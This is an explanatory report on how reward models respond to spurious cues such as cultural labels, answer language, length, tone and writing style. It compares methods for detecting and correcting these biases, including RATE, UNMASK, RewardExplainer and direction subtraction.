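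For the third step, the testers have to decide in advance what counts as "about equally often". If they accept anything from 45% to 55%, they need roughly 400 people per comparison, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. With 100 people, the margin would be about 10 points, too wide to distinguish indifference from a mild preference.

The fifth step needs a common scale. If a share p of people prefer the original, the Bradley–Terry formula run backwards gives the score difference that would predict this share:

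human effect = ln(p / (1 − p))

Reward models score on different scales, so it helps to divide each effect by the content effect, separately for people and for the model. This ratio measures how much a cue matters relative to a false statement about the custom.

In the earlier tipping example, answer A scores 10, its Spanish translation scores 7, and the version that calls a tip flattering scores 5. Removing "Chinese" lowers the score by 2 points. The human shares below are invented, and each stands for 400 people in the user's position.

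| Edit to answer A | People who prefer the original | Human effect | Model effect | Human effect relative to content | Model effect relative to content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tip becomes flattering | 95% | 2.94 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| "Chinese" removed | 50% | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Spanish, user reads both languages | 65% | 0.62 | 3 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Spanish, user reads only Chinese | 98% | 3.89 | 3 | 1.32 | 0.60 |

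The label is spurious here because it affects the model's score even though people don't care about it. Language is legitimate to consider for users who read both languages, but the model gives it almost three times the weight that they do. For users who read only Chinese, the model's 3-point penalty is less than half of what it should be. The model passes the comparative definition on every row, since neither 2 nor 3 exceeds 5, but it doesn't match people's judgement on any of the three cues.

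The formula measures how consistently people choose one version, so it gives the same value for a weak preference that everybody shares as for a strong one. Testers who care about the difference would need ratings as well as choices.

People can also be swayed by a cue that they would reject as a reason for their choice. If tired judges pick the longer answer, for example, length would look legitimate in this test. The testers should therefore also ask people whether they stand by the reason for their choice. If they don't, the cue is still spurious, and the testers have found a bias in people as well as in the model.

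### Style as something the user wants

The procedure gives a verdict for a particular user, and users prefer different styles. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes these differences in its benchmark. Each simulated user has a set of values, taken from a World Values Survey respondent, and style preferences: long or short answers, easy or difficult language, a confident or hesitant tone, and a warm or cold one. Combining 18 value profiles with 16 style profiles gives 288 users. A reward model receives a profile and chooses between two answers. Length, the textbook spurious cue, is therefore a reason to prefer an answer for some users and to reject it for others.

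Of the six models they tested, the best ones chose correctly more than 99% of the time when a profile contained only the statements relevant to the question. With the full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best accuracy was about 75%.

In one comparison, the models chose between an answer that fitted the user's values better but had the wrong style and one that had the right style. No instruction specified which mattered more. The models chose the answer with the right style about two times in three, an average margin of 32.83 percentage points. The bias remained when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements about values and four about style, so unequal amounts of text about each don't explain it.

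Choosing style over values is not necessarily a spurious correlation, since the user asked for both. But the models gave style much the same priority for users with very different profiles, and nothing in the profiles supported this. Whether real users would make the same choice is unknown, because the users were simulated and language models wrote the conversations, all in English. The case for calling a cue spurious is stronger when the models had no profile. Most then leaned towards longer, colder and more difficult answers and towards secular values, although they knew nothing about the user that could justify it.

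### Style as a cultural preference

If individuals differ in the style they want, groups may too. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, ICML 2026 workshop) describes training separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The training data came from PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from different countries scored chatbots' answers, often on controversial subjects.

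Their method, SCPO, starts from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. It first discards pairs of answers on which the global model clearly agrees with the annotator from the country, because these teach little about what is distinctive there. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

W = min(1, e^((r₊ − r₋)/β))

Here r₊ is the global model's score for the answer the annotator preferred, r₋ is its score for the rejected one, and β is a constant close to 1. The weight shrinks as the disagreement grows. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement may be a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to be an error or an extreme opinion.

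The table gives average accuracy over the seven countries, with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project as the starting point. The last column covers only the test pairs on which the country's annotator and the global model disagreed.

| Training | All pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Global model, no further training | 58.6% | 0% by construction |
| All of the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
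| Filter without weights | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| SCPO, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The gain over ordinary training is small on average, though it reached almost 7 points for Mexico in an untuned version. With a newer starting model, Tülu 3, the best version of SCPO averaged 63.0% against 62.9% for ordinary training. Oh and colleagues also used GlobalOpinionQA, which records how people in different countries answered survey questions. The similarity between the models' scores and the real distribution of answers rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100. That result covers only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, which they chose partly because SCPO had done best there on PRISM. Australia's figure fell slightly.

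Oh and colleagues observe that the preferences that SCPO weights most heavily often concern tone, style or depth of explanation, and seldom facts. They take this as a sign that the method finds culturally specific ways of communicating. For instance, a New Zealander gave 100 points to an answer that declined to take a definite view on teaching gender studies in schools, and 56 to one that offered an opinion. If such preferences differ between countries, a hesitant tone could be a spurious cue in a reward model for one country and a legitimate reason for a score in a model for another.

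There is little evidence for this. The paper prints four examples of high-weight pairs, each from a single annotator. In two of them, the global model preferred the same answer as the annotator, so those two can't illustrate a distinctive preference. The conversations are all in English, including those from Chile and Mexico. Oh and colleagues warn against treating disagreement with the global model as an authentic cultural value, which they say would take ethnographic work to establish.

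The formula may also have produced part of the pattern. Suppose the global model wrongly treats tips as welcome in China and scores answer B 2 points above answer A. If a Chinese annotator prefers A, the pair gets a weight of e^(−2) ≈ 0.14 with β = 1. A preference for a warmer tone, where the global model's scores differ by only 0.3, gets 0.74. For the same loss, the tone pair would count about five times as much in SCPO's training, so SCPO favours tone over corrections of confident factual mistakes. That may suit a dataset of controversial conversations, but for customs the factual corrections seem to deserve more weight.

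The procedure described above could test the idea. Judges in two countries would compare the same formal and informal versions of an answer, and researchers would check whether the two groups' preferences differ by more than chance.

### Norms that nobody states

In everyday situations the relevant custom often goes unmentioned. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a reward model for such cases in *CRISP*. They collected about 1,600 norms from three existing datasets and had language models turn them into scenes from 19 cultures. Other language models revised each scene until the norm could be inferred from the details but was not stated outright. The input still names the culture, but a good answer may simply be an action, so the answer often contains no cultural label to remove.

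For a controlled test, they wrote three answers to each of a set of scenes. One followed the norm, one was sensible but left out the decisive action, and one recommended the opposite action. The three were meant to be comparable in fluency, style and length, a kind of matching the CARB edits lack. General reward models often scored the answer that followed the norm above the one that left out the decisive action, but they were considerably less reliable when the alternative recommended the opposite action.

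In one scene, a colleague in Germany receives a farewell present at work. The appropriate answer is to open it in front of the group, but the general reward models gave a higher score to thanking everyone warmly and opening it later in private. Politeness is a surface cue here, but it is usually a good reason to prefer a piece of etiquette advice. It led to the wrong score in this case because the polite answer recommended the wrong action for Germany. The same answer would be right in a place where people open presents in private.

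Yuan and colleagues trained a model whose choices from sets of 16 answers averaged 3.92 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.83 for the best general reward model and 3.60 for random choice. The same language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, supplied the ratings for both training and this test, so some of the gain may come from learning how that model rates answers. On a second benchmark with its own grading method, all seven general reward models did worse than random selection when choosing from 16 answers, and the new model did better.

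Yuan and colleagues cite a 2026 study for the claim that existing reward models have trouble with culturally grounded preferences. That study is the CARB paper by Zhang and colleagues, listed under the year of its conference, so the citation adds no independent support. The results on the three matched answers add some independent support, although both teams include researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and Peng Cheng Laboratory.

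### One standard for a culture, or several

The human-judgement procedure relies on people from the culture, who may disagree. One view is that a reward model should still apply a single standard per culture. Some customs are widely shared, and a visitor who asks about tipping wants to know what most people expect. Developers often know a user's country and little else, and Ghate and colleagues point out that real value profiles would raise questions of privacy and consent. Also, if every individual's taste counted, almost any cue would be a legitimate reason for somebody, and nobody could call a reward model unreliable for a culture as a whole.

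The opposing view is that a single standard treats the majority's preference as if everyone shared it. Oh and colleagues say that national averages can hide the views of minorities within a country. Yuan and colleagues likewise describe their norms as references for a context, which members of a culture need not follow. Their own statistics show how broad a national label can be, since they count norms from Hong Kong under China and norms labelled African American under the United States. The dataset itself keeps the original labels.

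Reward scores can accurately reflect a disagreement within a population, but always choosing the highest-scoring answer ignores the minority. Suppose 60% of people in a country prefer a formal answer and 40% an informal one. A reward model that fits these preferences perfectly scores the formal answer ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 higher, which correctly indicates a close division. Best-of-N selection then returns the formal answer every time, so the 40% never get the answer they prefer.

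The test for spurious features can also give the wrong result when judges disagree. Suppose half the judges are older people who prefer the formal version, and half are younger people who prefer the informal one equally strongly. Together they choose each version 50% of the time, so the test would class formality as spurious, even though every judge counted it as a reason. Testers therefore need to look at each group's choices separately before combining them, which means they must first think of age, region or religion as a possible division.

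Neither view fits all of CARB's domains. On tipping, a single standard with room for exceptions is reasonable, and an answer that gets the custom wrong is wrong for users of any age. On the values items, a rejected answer may be the sincere opinion of a minority. A reward model that ranks such an answer first has departed from the survey average, but this alone doesn't show that the model relied on a spurious cue. For tone and length, it makes sense to specify the user or to accept more than one answer as correct.

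## How else can reliance on spurious features be detected?

The CARB experiment compares a correct answer with an edited copy. This kind of test covers only the cues that someone thought to edit, and it relies on each edit changing nothing else. Researchers working on reward models for general chat and mathematics have developed methods that each address one of these problems.

### Correlation and intervention

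In the simplest check, a developer collects many scored answers, without editing them, and sees whether those with a suspected cue score higher on average. But the result also depends on what else those answers have in common.

In an invented example, a reward model gives 8 points to a correct answer and 4 to a wrong one, regardless of length. Its developer tests it on equal numbers of long and short answers, and the long ones happen to be more accurate. A second reward model uses the same scores but adds 1.6 points to every long answer, and its developer tests it on answers where the short ones are more accurate.

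| Reward model | Long answers that are correct | Short answers that are correct | Average score, long | Average score, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores length | 80% | 40% | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Adds 1.6 points for length | 40% | 80% | 7.2 | 7.2 |

The first model appears to favour length although it ignores it. The second appears neutral although it rewards length directly.

In this example, a developer would solve the problem by comparing long and short answers only among the correct ones, because accuracy is the only other property that matters. But real answers differ in many properties at once. Answers that contain the word "Chinese" may also be more specific, better sourced or more formal, and a developer would have to list and label every such property before comparing answers that are otherwise alike.

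Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, express the difference in two formulas. Let W be 1 if an answer has the cue and 0 if it doesn't, and let R be the score. The simple comparison estimates

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0],

the difference between the average scores of two different groups of answers. The effect of the cue is instead

E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))],

where Y(1) and Y(0) are the same answer with and without the cue. Only one of the two versions normally exists, so somebody has to write the other.

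To show how far the simple comparison can go wrong, Reber and colleagues tested it on a classifier instead of a reward model. The classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative, so its output should depend very little on length. They built a series of test sets of about 9,000 reviews each. Across the series, the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. The simple estimate of the effect of length changed greatly from set to set, although the classifier stayed the same.

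### Rewriting each answer twice

One way to get the missing version is to have a language model rewrite the answer, changing only the cue, but language models don't follow this instruction perfectly. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o almost always corrected spelling mistakes too, whatever they had asked it to change.

Researchers tested for reliance on spurious features using a cue that should have almost no effect on a film review's score, namely whether the review starts with a vowel. They added spelling mistakes only to the reviews that did. A widely used reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM, scored three versions of one such review, which began "It wsa great to see".

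| Version | Starts with a vowel | Spelling mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if starting with a vowel lowered the score by two points. The second rewrite restores the vowel but not the mistakes, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect, −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0.

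The same cancellation works for any side effect that both rewrites share. Call the cue's effect on the score e and the effect of the rewriter's unrequested changes s. The original's score includes e but not s, and the first rewrite's includes s but not e, so they differ by e − s. The second rewrite's score includes both, so it differs from the first rewrite's by e. RATE averages the difference between the two rewrites over many answers. For answers that originally lack the cue, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it, so RATE subtracts the second rewrite's score from the first's.

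Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct under two main assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must have the same distribution whichever way it changes the cue, and they must add to the score without interacting with the cue. Estimates for individual answers can still be wrong, because the errors cancel only on average. In the vowel test, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero as the share of misspelt words increased, while the simple comparison and the single rewrite moved further from zero.

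The CARB edits are single rewrites in this sense. In the earlier example, answer A, the correct statement about tipping, scored 10 in Chinese and 7 in Spanish translation. Suppose someone translates the Spanish version back into Chinese and it scores 9. RATE would put the effect of language at 9 − 7 = 2 points and attribute the remaining point of the original 3-point gap to other changes the translator made.

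However, translation may not satisfy the assumptions. If the translator writes clumsier Spanish than Chinese, the estimate still includes the effect of that clumsiness. Losses may also accumulate. If the second translation lowers the score as much as the first, each lowers it by half a point, and the effect of language is 2.5 points, halfway between the two estimates. Zhang and colleagues' rephrased answers, a different control, show how much a score changes when someone rewrites an answer within one language, but they contain no translation errors.

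The choice of estimate also matters for real reward models. Reber and colleagues tested several near the top of the RewardBench leaderboard at the time. The simple comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the apparent preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the simple comparison. They also tested a model designed to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length. The improvement on length was smaller by RATE's estimate than it first appeared, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

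Adding a cue and removing it can have effects of different sizes, so RATE estimates them separately. For the explicit cultural label, it would use answers that contain "Chinese" to estimate the effect of removal and answers that don't to estimate the effect of addition. The CARB experiment removes the label from correct answers, so it provides evidence only about the effect of removal.

The method is affordable, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But someone has to name the cue, and a language model has to be able to change it sensibly. When Reber and colleagues asked for a different sentiment in a neutral question about folding clothes, the rewrites included phrases such as "annoyingly the same size". Asking a model to make an answer "more Chinese" would probably go wrong in the same way, whereas removing a word or changing the language is well defined.

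RATE also does not show whether a property should affect the score. It can measure the effect of helpfulness as readily as that of spelling mistakes.

### Crossing content with style

Another approach is to vary content and style separately and check which one determines the ranking. RM-Bench, a benchmark from 2024, pairs a correct and a wrong answer to each question and gives both in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with headings and lists. This allows nine comparisons per question. The hardest ones set a plain correct answer against an elaborate wrong one, and leading reward models of the time did worse than chance on them.

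For the tipping question, such a comparison would pair one plain sentence saying that a tip is demeaning with a long, neatly formatted answer that recommends tipping. People can disagree about whether formatting is a legitimate advantage and still accept the test, as long as they agree that formatting shouldn't make a false statement beat a true one.

Later results show that the preference for long answers has partly reversed. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models. Three are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and one is from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

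They used school mathematics problems, where an answer can grow much longer and stay correct. A language model tried each problem 100 times, and they kept one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words on average) per problem. They then had the same model expand the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one.

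| Reward model | Correct solution at its original length | Correct solution expanded |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when their lengths were similar, but it chose the correct solution 84% of the time when that solution was also much longer. The four newer models chose the correct solution less often when it was much longer. Fein and colleagues attribute this drop to training data that developers had selected to remove the preference for length, but that overcorrected it. The language model may also have introduced mistakes while expanding the solutions, which would justify lower scores and explain part of the drop.

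Results from the same reward models also show that correlations can mislead. On RewardBench 2, the AllenAI model's scores correlated with length at 0.37, which suggests a moderate preference for long answers. In the mathematics test, however, expanding a correct solution lowered the same model's accuracy by 25 percentage points. The two tests use different questions, so the figures don't strictly contradict each other, but anyone who had seen only the correlation would have corrected the model in the wrong direction for mathematics.

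Crossed designs already exist for cultural preferences. Ghate and colleagues' EVALUESTEER puts a user's values in conflict with the user's preferred style, and Yuan and colleagues matched their answers for style and length. Neither design varies the language of the answer or the explicit cultural label.

### Searching for cues in the data

All the methods so far require the developer to name a cue first, so a developer who has never thought of headings as a cue will not test for them.

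Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for text classifiers. Their procedure has four steps before any model comes under test.

1. A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels. It proposes surface patterns that recur in the texts but aren't logically necessary for the task.
2. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any text, such as "contains *never* or *no*" or "has more than three list items".
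3. The program repairs faulty code and merges patterns that are nearly the same.
4. It runs the remaining patterns on the labelled data and keeps those associated with a label. The association has to appear in one part of the data and again in another, with a correction for the number of patterns tested.

An odds ratio measures how strongly a pattern is associated with a label. It is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. A ratio of 1 means no association.

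The procedure then edits texts to test whether a trained classifier uses a pattern. One language model removes the pattern without changing the correct label, the code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks the label. If the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern falls significantly, the procedure counts the pattern as one the classifier uses.

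This last step changes the conclusions considerably. On a dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the search kept ten patterns. A classifier based on BERT used nine of them, while one based on the stronger RoBERTa used six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.0, had no significant effect on either classifier. That result is weak evidence because it comes from only 27 edited texts, and a test of that size would detect an effect as small as the one observed only about a third of the time.

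In film reviews, the search found words such as "terrible" and "excellent", which express the opinion that the classifier is supposed to detect. The average odds ratio was about 5. The editing step then showed that the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns with enough examples. Its prediction hardly changed when other words conveyed the same opinion.

The result closest to an explicit cultural label comes from online comments that people had marked as toxic or not. Ravuru and Srivastava gave their program no list of groups, yet seven of the ten patterns it kept were words about ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or related social issues. Removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered BERT's estimated probability that a comment was toxic by 52 percentage points. This is an upper limit for the names alone, because the edits also removed any other detected patterns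 in the same comment. The result shows that naming a group can greatly change a program's score, although this classifier was not a reward model.

For reward models, Ravuru and Srivastava ran only the search. They applied it to RewardBench 2, a test set of prompts with preferred and rejected answers, and analysed its six parts separately:

- In the part on staying on topic, nine of the ten strongest patterns concerned length or formatting rather than particular words, and they marked the rejected answers.
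- In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161, and every answer with the pattern carried the same label.
- In the part made up of ties, length still had an odds ratio of 2.0, although this part should contain no such signal.
- In mathematics, the strongest pattern was an opening in the manner of a teacher, and in factual questions it was the presence of headings.
- In the part on following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

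The search examined the data without a reward model, so it shows that a model could use these patterns to score well on the benchmark, but not that any model does. A pattern that predicts the label also isn't necessarily spurious. If the preferred answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, an apology that accompanies the refusal will predict the label almost perfectly. A reward model is then correct to respond to the refusal, but not to respond to the word "sorry" regardless of context.

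The search could show whether the language models that wrote many of CARB's wrong answers left traces in the wording, which comparing average lengths leaves open. Such traces would appear as patterns that predict which answer is wrong without any knowledge of the custom. The search would easily handle the explicit cultural label and the language of an answer, since a line of code can detect both. It can't express topic, tone or politeness, so it would miss cues such as the warm but inappropriate advice about opening a present in Germany.

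### Generating explanations for a particular reward model

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from the reward model instead of the data. They train a language model to compare a higher-scoring and a lower-scoring answer to the same prompt and describe what the reward model might have rewarded. They then put each description through two tests.

1. Another language model adds the described behaviour to the lower-scoring answer. The score should rise.
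2. It removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring answer. The score should fall.

Descriptions that pass both tests become positive training examples and others become negative ones, so the explainer learns from the reward model's reactions.

Testing in both directions gives some protection against the side effects that RATE corrects. If every rewrite also polishes the text and the reward model scores polished text higher, the first test becomes too easy to pass, but the second becomes harder. The criterion depends only on the direction of the change, though, so a description of a tiny effect can pass.

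Most descriptions still fail at least one of the two tests. He and colleagues evaluated three target reward models, each on 300 new pairs of answers with three descriptions per pair. After training, between 38% and 48% of the descriptions passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. GPT-4o without this training reached 35% to 38%, and an older method that chooses from a fixed list of properties reached 19% to 23%. If each rewrite moved the score up or down at random, a description would pass both tests a quarter of the time. The trained explainer does better than that, but a single description from it is still a hypothesis.

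He and colleagues then looked for general biases in one of the reward models, RM-Mistral-7B. From 50 pairs of answers they obtained six candidates:

- padding that repeats the same content
- formal or prestigious wording
- restating details from the user's question
- mentioning related uses that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- precise statements of uncertainty

The differences can be small. In one of their examples, the more prestigious version of "You can expect around 70% accuracy" is "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%".

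To test whether the candidates were useful, they rewrote rejected answers to contain one of the six behaviours and trained the reward model to still reject them. Its accuracy on a benchmark of misleading answers rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 2.5 of the 8.5 percentage points came from targeting the biases. Accuracy on a general benchmark fell slightly, from 63.5% to 62.2%.

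He et al. used a separate model, GPT-5.5, to combine the descriptions and pick out the behaviours that might be spurious. This step is the most doubtful one for cultural preferences. Formal wording, restating what the other person said and avoiding bluntness are polite in some settings, but a language model's judgement of whether they add substance may reflect the norms of its training texts. Native judges would have to review the list before anyone trained a reward model against it.

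### Biases that remain in strong reward models

Fein and colleagues study four biases besides length. They show that these biases persist in models with high benchmark scores, and they test whether removing a cue from a model's internal representation also removes its influence on the score the model assigns.

Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before only the correct answer lowered the accuracy of the five reward models by an average of 22.6 percentage points. When both answers were wrong, most of the models strongly preferred the confident one, although a wrong answer does less harm if it admits doubt. The order of options in multiple-choice questions also affected accuracy. In the mathematics questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 percentage points for the older DeBERTa model and 7.6 to 17.2 for the newer models.

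To test whether reward models favor agreement with the user, researchers selected questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward models then preferred the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

The remaining bias concerns the writing style of particular language models. To measure it, Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers by 24 language models and had ten language models calculate how probable each answer was. For each of the ten, they computed

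Δs = s(this model) − median of s over the other nine,

where s is the logarithm of the answer's probability divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes what makes a text probable to language models in general. A high Δs means that the answer resembles the writing of one model in particular.

They then correlated Δs with the reward scores. The average correlation, ignoring signs, was between 0.08 and 0.12 for each reward model, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked. Some correlations were larger. All five reward models gave higher scores to answers that resembled the writing of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37, the highest of which corresponds to about 14% of the variation.

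Fein and colleagues conclude that style contaminates the scores, but their evidence is a correlation with the weakness described at the start of this section. Answers that resemble Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may simply be better. The three Skywork models gave lower scores to answers that resembled the older Llama 2 models, which fits that explanation. It doesn't explain everything, because resemblance to Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family as Qwen2.5, had correlations of only 0.06 to 0.15. A stronger test would rewrite the same content in the style of each language model and compare the scores, preferably with two rewrites.

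If the bias is real, it matters for benchmarks like CARB, where language models wrote many of the answers. When different models write the correct and incorrect answers, a reward model's preference for a certain style can raise or lower its measured accuracy, even if its knowledge of a custom is unchanged.

To correct the biases, Fein and colleagues work on the list of numbers by which a reward model represents a prompt and an answer. They average this list over examples with the cue and over examples without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that stands for the cue. From the representation h of a new answer they subtract the part that lies along this direction:

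h′ = h − α(p · h)p

With α = 1, the subtraction is complete.

For example, suppose each representation has two numbers, p = (1, 0), and the reward model's score is the first number plus half the second. A long answer with the representation (3, 4) scores 5, and its short version, with (1, 4), scores 3. After the subtraction, both become (0, 4) and score 2, so length no longer affects the score. If correctness had also raised the first number, the subtraction would have removed that information too.

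The correction worked well for length. The AllenAI model's accuracy with expanded solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, close to the 81.9% it reached with solutions of the original length. The DeBERTa model's apparent success with long solutions disappeared, as its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. For uncertainty, the average loss of 22.6 percentage points shrank to roughly zero. Applying several corrections at once lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%.

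The length correction made little practical difference for the newer models. When each reward model chose among 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, the correction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. All of that gain came from the DeBERTa model, whose accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. None of the other four changed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

The same correction did not work for agreement with the user. In multiple-choice mathematics, the corrected AllenAI model followed wrong suggestions in 88.7% of cases, up from 75.6%. When the user was right and the model had been wrong, it followed the suggestion in only 27.6% of cases, down from 96.3%. Fein and colleagues conclude that the direction for agreement also carries useful information. They also found no single direction that captured the style of language models.

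The same could be true of the explicit cultural label. A direction computed from answers with and without the word "Chinese" may also carry information about which country an answer describes, and a reward model needs that information to judge the custom. Other researchers separate such mixed signals with sparse autoencoders, which split a representation into many smaller features.

### Choosing a method

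The methods differ in what a developer must know beforehand and in what the result supports.

| Method | Must someone name the cue first? | Does it establish an effect on the score? | Basis for calling the cue spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation in scored answers | Yes | No | None |
| RATE | Yes | Yes, if side effects are alike in both directions | None |
| Content crossed with style | Yes | Yes, if the versions differ only in style | The premise that correct content should win |
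| UNMASK's search of preference data | No | No, since it involves no reward model | A language model's view of what the task requires |
| RewardExplainer | No | Yes, but only the direction | A language model's filter |
| Subtracting a direction | Yes | Yes, for whatever the direction contains | The researchers' choice of cue |

Crossing content with style comes closest to showing whether a feature is legitimate, but only for questions with a correct answer. It therefore suits CARB's items on customs, such as the tipping question, better than its items on values.

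The experiments in *RATE*, *UNMASK*, *RewardExplainer* and *One Bias After Another* do not test how reward models judge cultural content. For CARB, the methods would work best in combination. UNMASK's search could first look for patterns that separate CARB's correct answers from its wrong ones. Double rewriting could then measure how much each pattern changes a given reward model's score. The explicit cultural label and the language of the answer would be tested even if the search did not find them. For the cues with a sizeable effect, people from the culture would compare the same pairs of rewritten answers. These pairs would use the second rewrite instead of the original because human judges may also react to corrected spelling or smoother wording.

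## How far do language, dialect and the underlying model shift scores?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether translating an answer changes its score in five classifier-based reward models, and all five showed language bias. A model that scored an answer only on the custom it describes would give a translation the same score. Other researchers have found score differences linked to dialect and to the reward model's underlying language model.

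### One question, answers in ten languages

For each language, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 items from CARB's customs domain. They left the question in its original language, translated the answer into ten languages and had each reward model score every version. They compared each score with the score for the answer in the question's language. The consistency measure introduced earlier, e^(−k|Δ|), turns each difference Δ into a number between 0 and 1.

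The choice of k affects more than the size of the result. It can also reverse the order of two reward models, as in this invented example:

| Reward model | Score change in Spanish | Score change in Thai | Average consistency, k = 0.1 | Average consistency, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | −6 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Y | −2 | −2 | 0.82 | 0.14 |

Model Y scores e^(−0.1 × 2) ≈ 0.82 with k = 0.1 and e^(−1 × 2) ≈ 0.14 with k = 1. When k is large, a change of 2 points counts as almost complete failure, so model X ranks higher because it gets one language exactly right. When k is small, the same change lowers the result only slightly, so model X's lead in Spanish (1 against 0.82) is smaller than its deficit in Thai (0.55 against 0.82).

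Reward models that did better on CARB were generally more consistent. The strongest of the five, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, was most consistent when the question was in Chinese. Two others, GRM-Llama3-8B and GRM-gemma2-2B, showed what Zhang and colleagues call a bias towards English. They suggest that consistency depends on the languages of the text the underlying models were pretrained on, which they say was mostly Chinese for Qwen and mostly English for Llama and Gemma.

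This is plausible, but three models are weak evidence for it. The Skywork model also differs from the other two in its preference data and training method, and either could explain the result. "Bias" has an unusual meaning here. High consistency for Chinese questions means that answers in other languages score about the same as Chinese ones, so the model works best with Chinese questions but doesn't necessarily favour Chinese answers. The measure can't show whether a translation scored higher or lower than the original, because it uses the absolute value of Δ.

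### Translating the question as well

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) report what looks like the opposite pattern. They scored parallel texts in 23 languages with four reward models. English got the lowest average score, and Greek, Hebrew, Arabic and Hindi got the highest. Languages with a smaller share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, tended to have higher average scores (rank correlation −0.81).

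Four language models that rated answers from 1 to 5 showed a similar pattern, with averages from 3.20 for Italian to 3.71 for Hindi. Zhou and colleagues also translated the rating instructions, which may account for part of the difference between languages. The reward models received no instructions, so this could not have affected their scores.

The two studies can both be right because they translated different things. Zhou and colleagues translated the question and the answer together, so the two always matched. Zhang and colleagues translated only the answer. A simple formula separates the effects:

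score = content + b(language of the answer) − m

Here b is a bonus or penalty for the language itself, and m is a penalty that applies only when the question and answer are in different languages. Whether m is legitimate depends on what the user wants.

Suppose the correct answer about tipping scores 10 when the question and answer are both in Chinese, 11 when both are in Arabic, and 7 when the question is in Chinese but the answer is in Arabic. The bonus for Arabic over Chinese is then 1 point and the mismatch penalty is 4, since 10 + 1 − 4 = 7. Translating both texts from Chinese to Arabic would raise the score by 1 point, but translating only the answer would lower it by 3 because the mismatch penalty would also apply.

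To measure both effects, researchers would need to score the same items in every combination of question and answer language. CARB doesn't include these combinations because each of its ten languages has its own items about its own culture.

The title of Zhou and colleagues' paper is also broader than their evidence. All 23 languages count as mid- or high-resource in the classification they use, so "lower-resource" means languages such as Greek and Hebrew, not languages with very little text. More importantly, they scored only the rejected answer from each pair, because rejected answers had a wider spread of scores. A model that handles Hindi less well than English may fail to detect the flaws in a bad Hindi answer and score it too high. It may also fail to detect the strengths of a good one and score it too low. That would mean the model is worse at separating good answers from bad ones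 in Hindi, not that it scores Hindi answers higher in general.

Several of their results fit this explanation:

- The four reward models chose the better answer in about 94% of English pairs but only 84% of Hindi pairs, averaged over general chat and safety questions.
- After correcting for each language's average, scores varied most in English and least in Persian, Turkish and Hindi.
- The Llama-based Skywork model gave English the lowest average in all four categories of question, while BTRM, which is based on Qwen, gave Chinese the lowest in three of the four.

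The last result also somewhat supports Zhang and colleagues' hypothesis about pretraining, since each model gave bad answers the lowest scores in the language it supposedly handles best. The other two reward models show no such clear pattern. Scoring the better answers as well would show whether the languages at the top of the list get higher scores in general.

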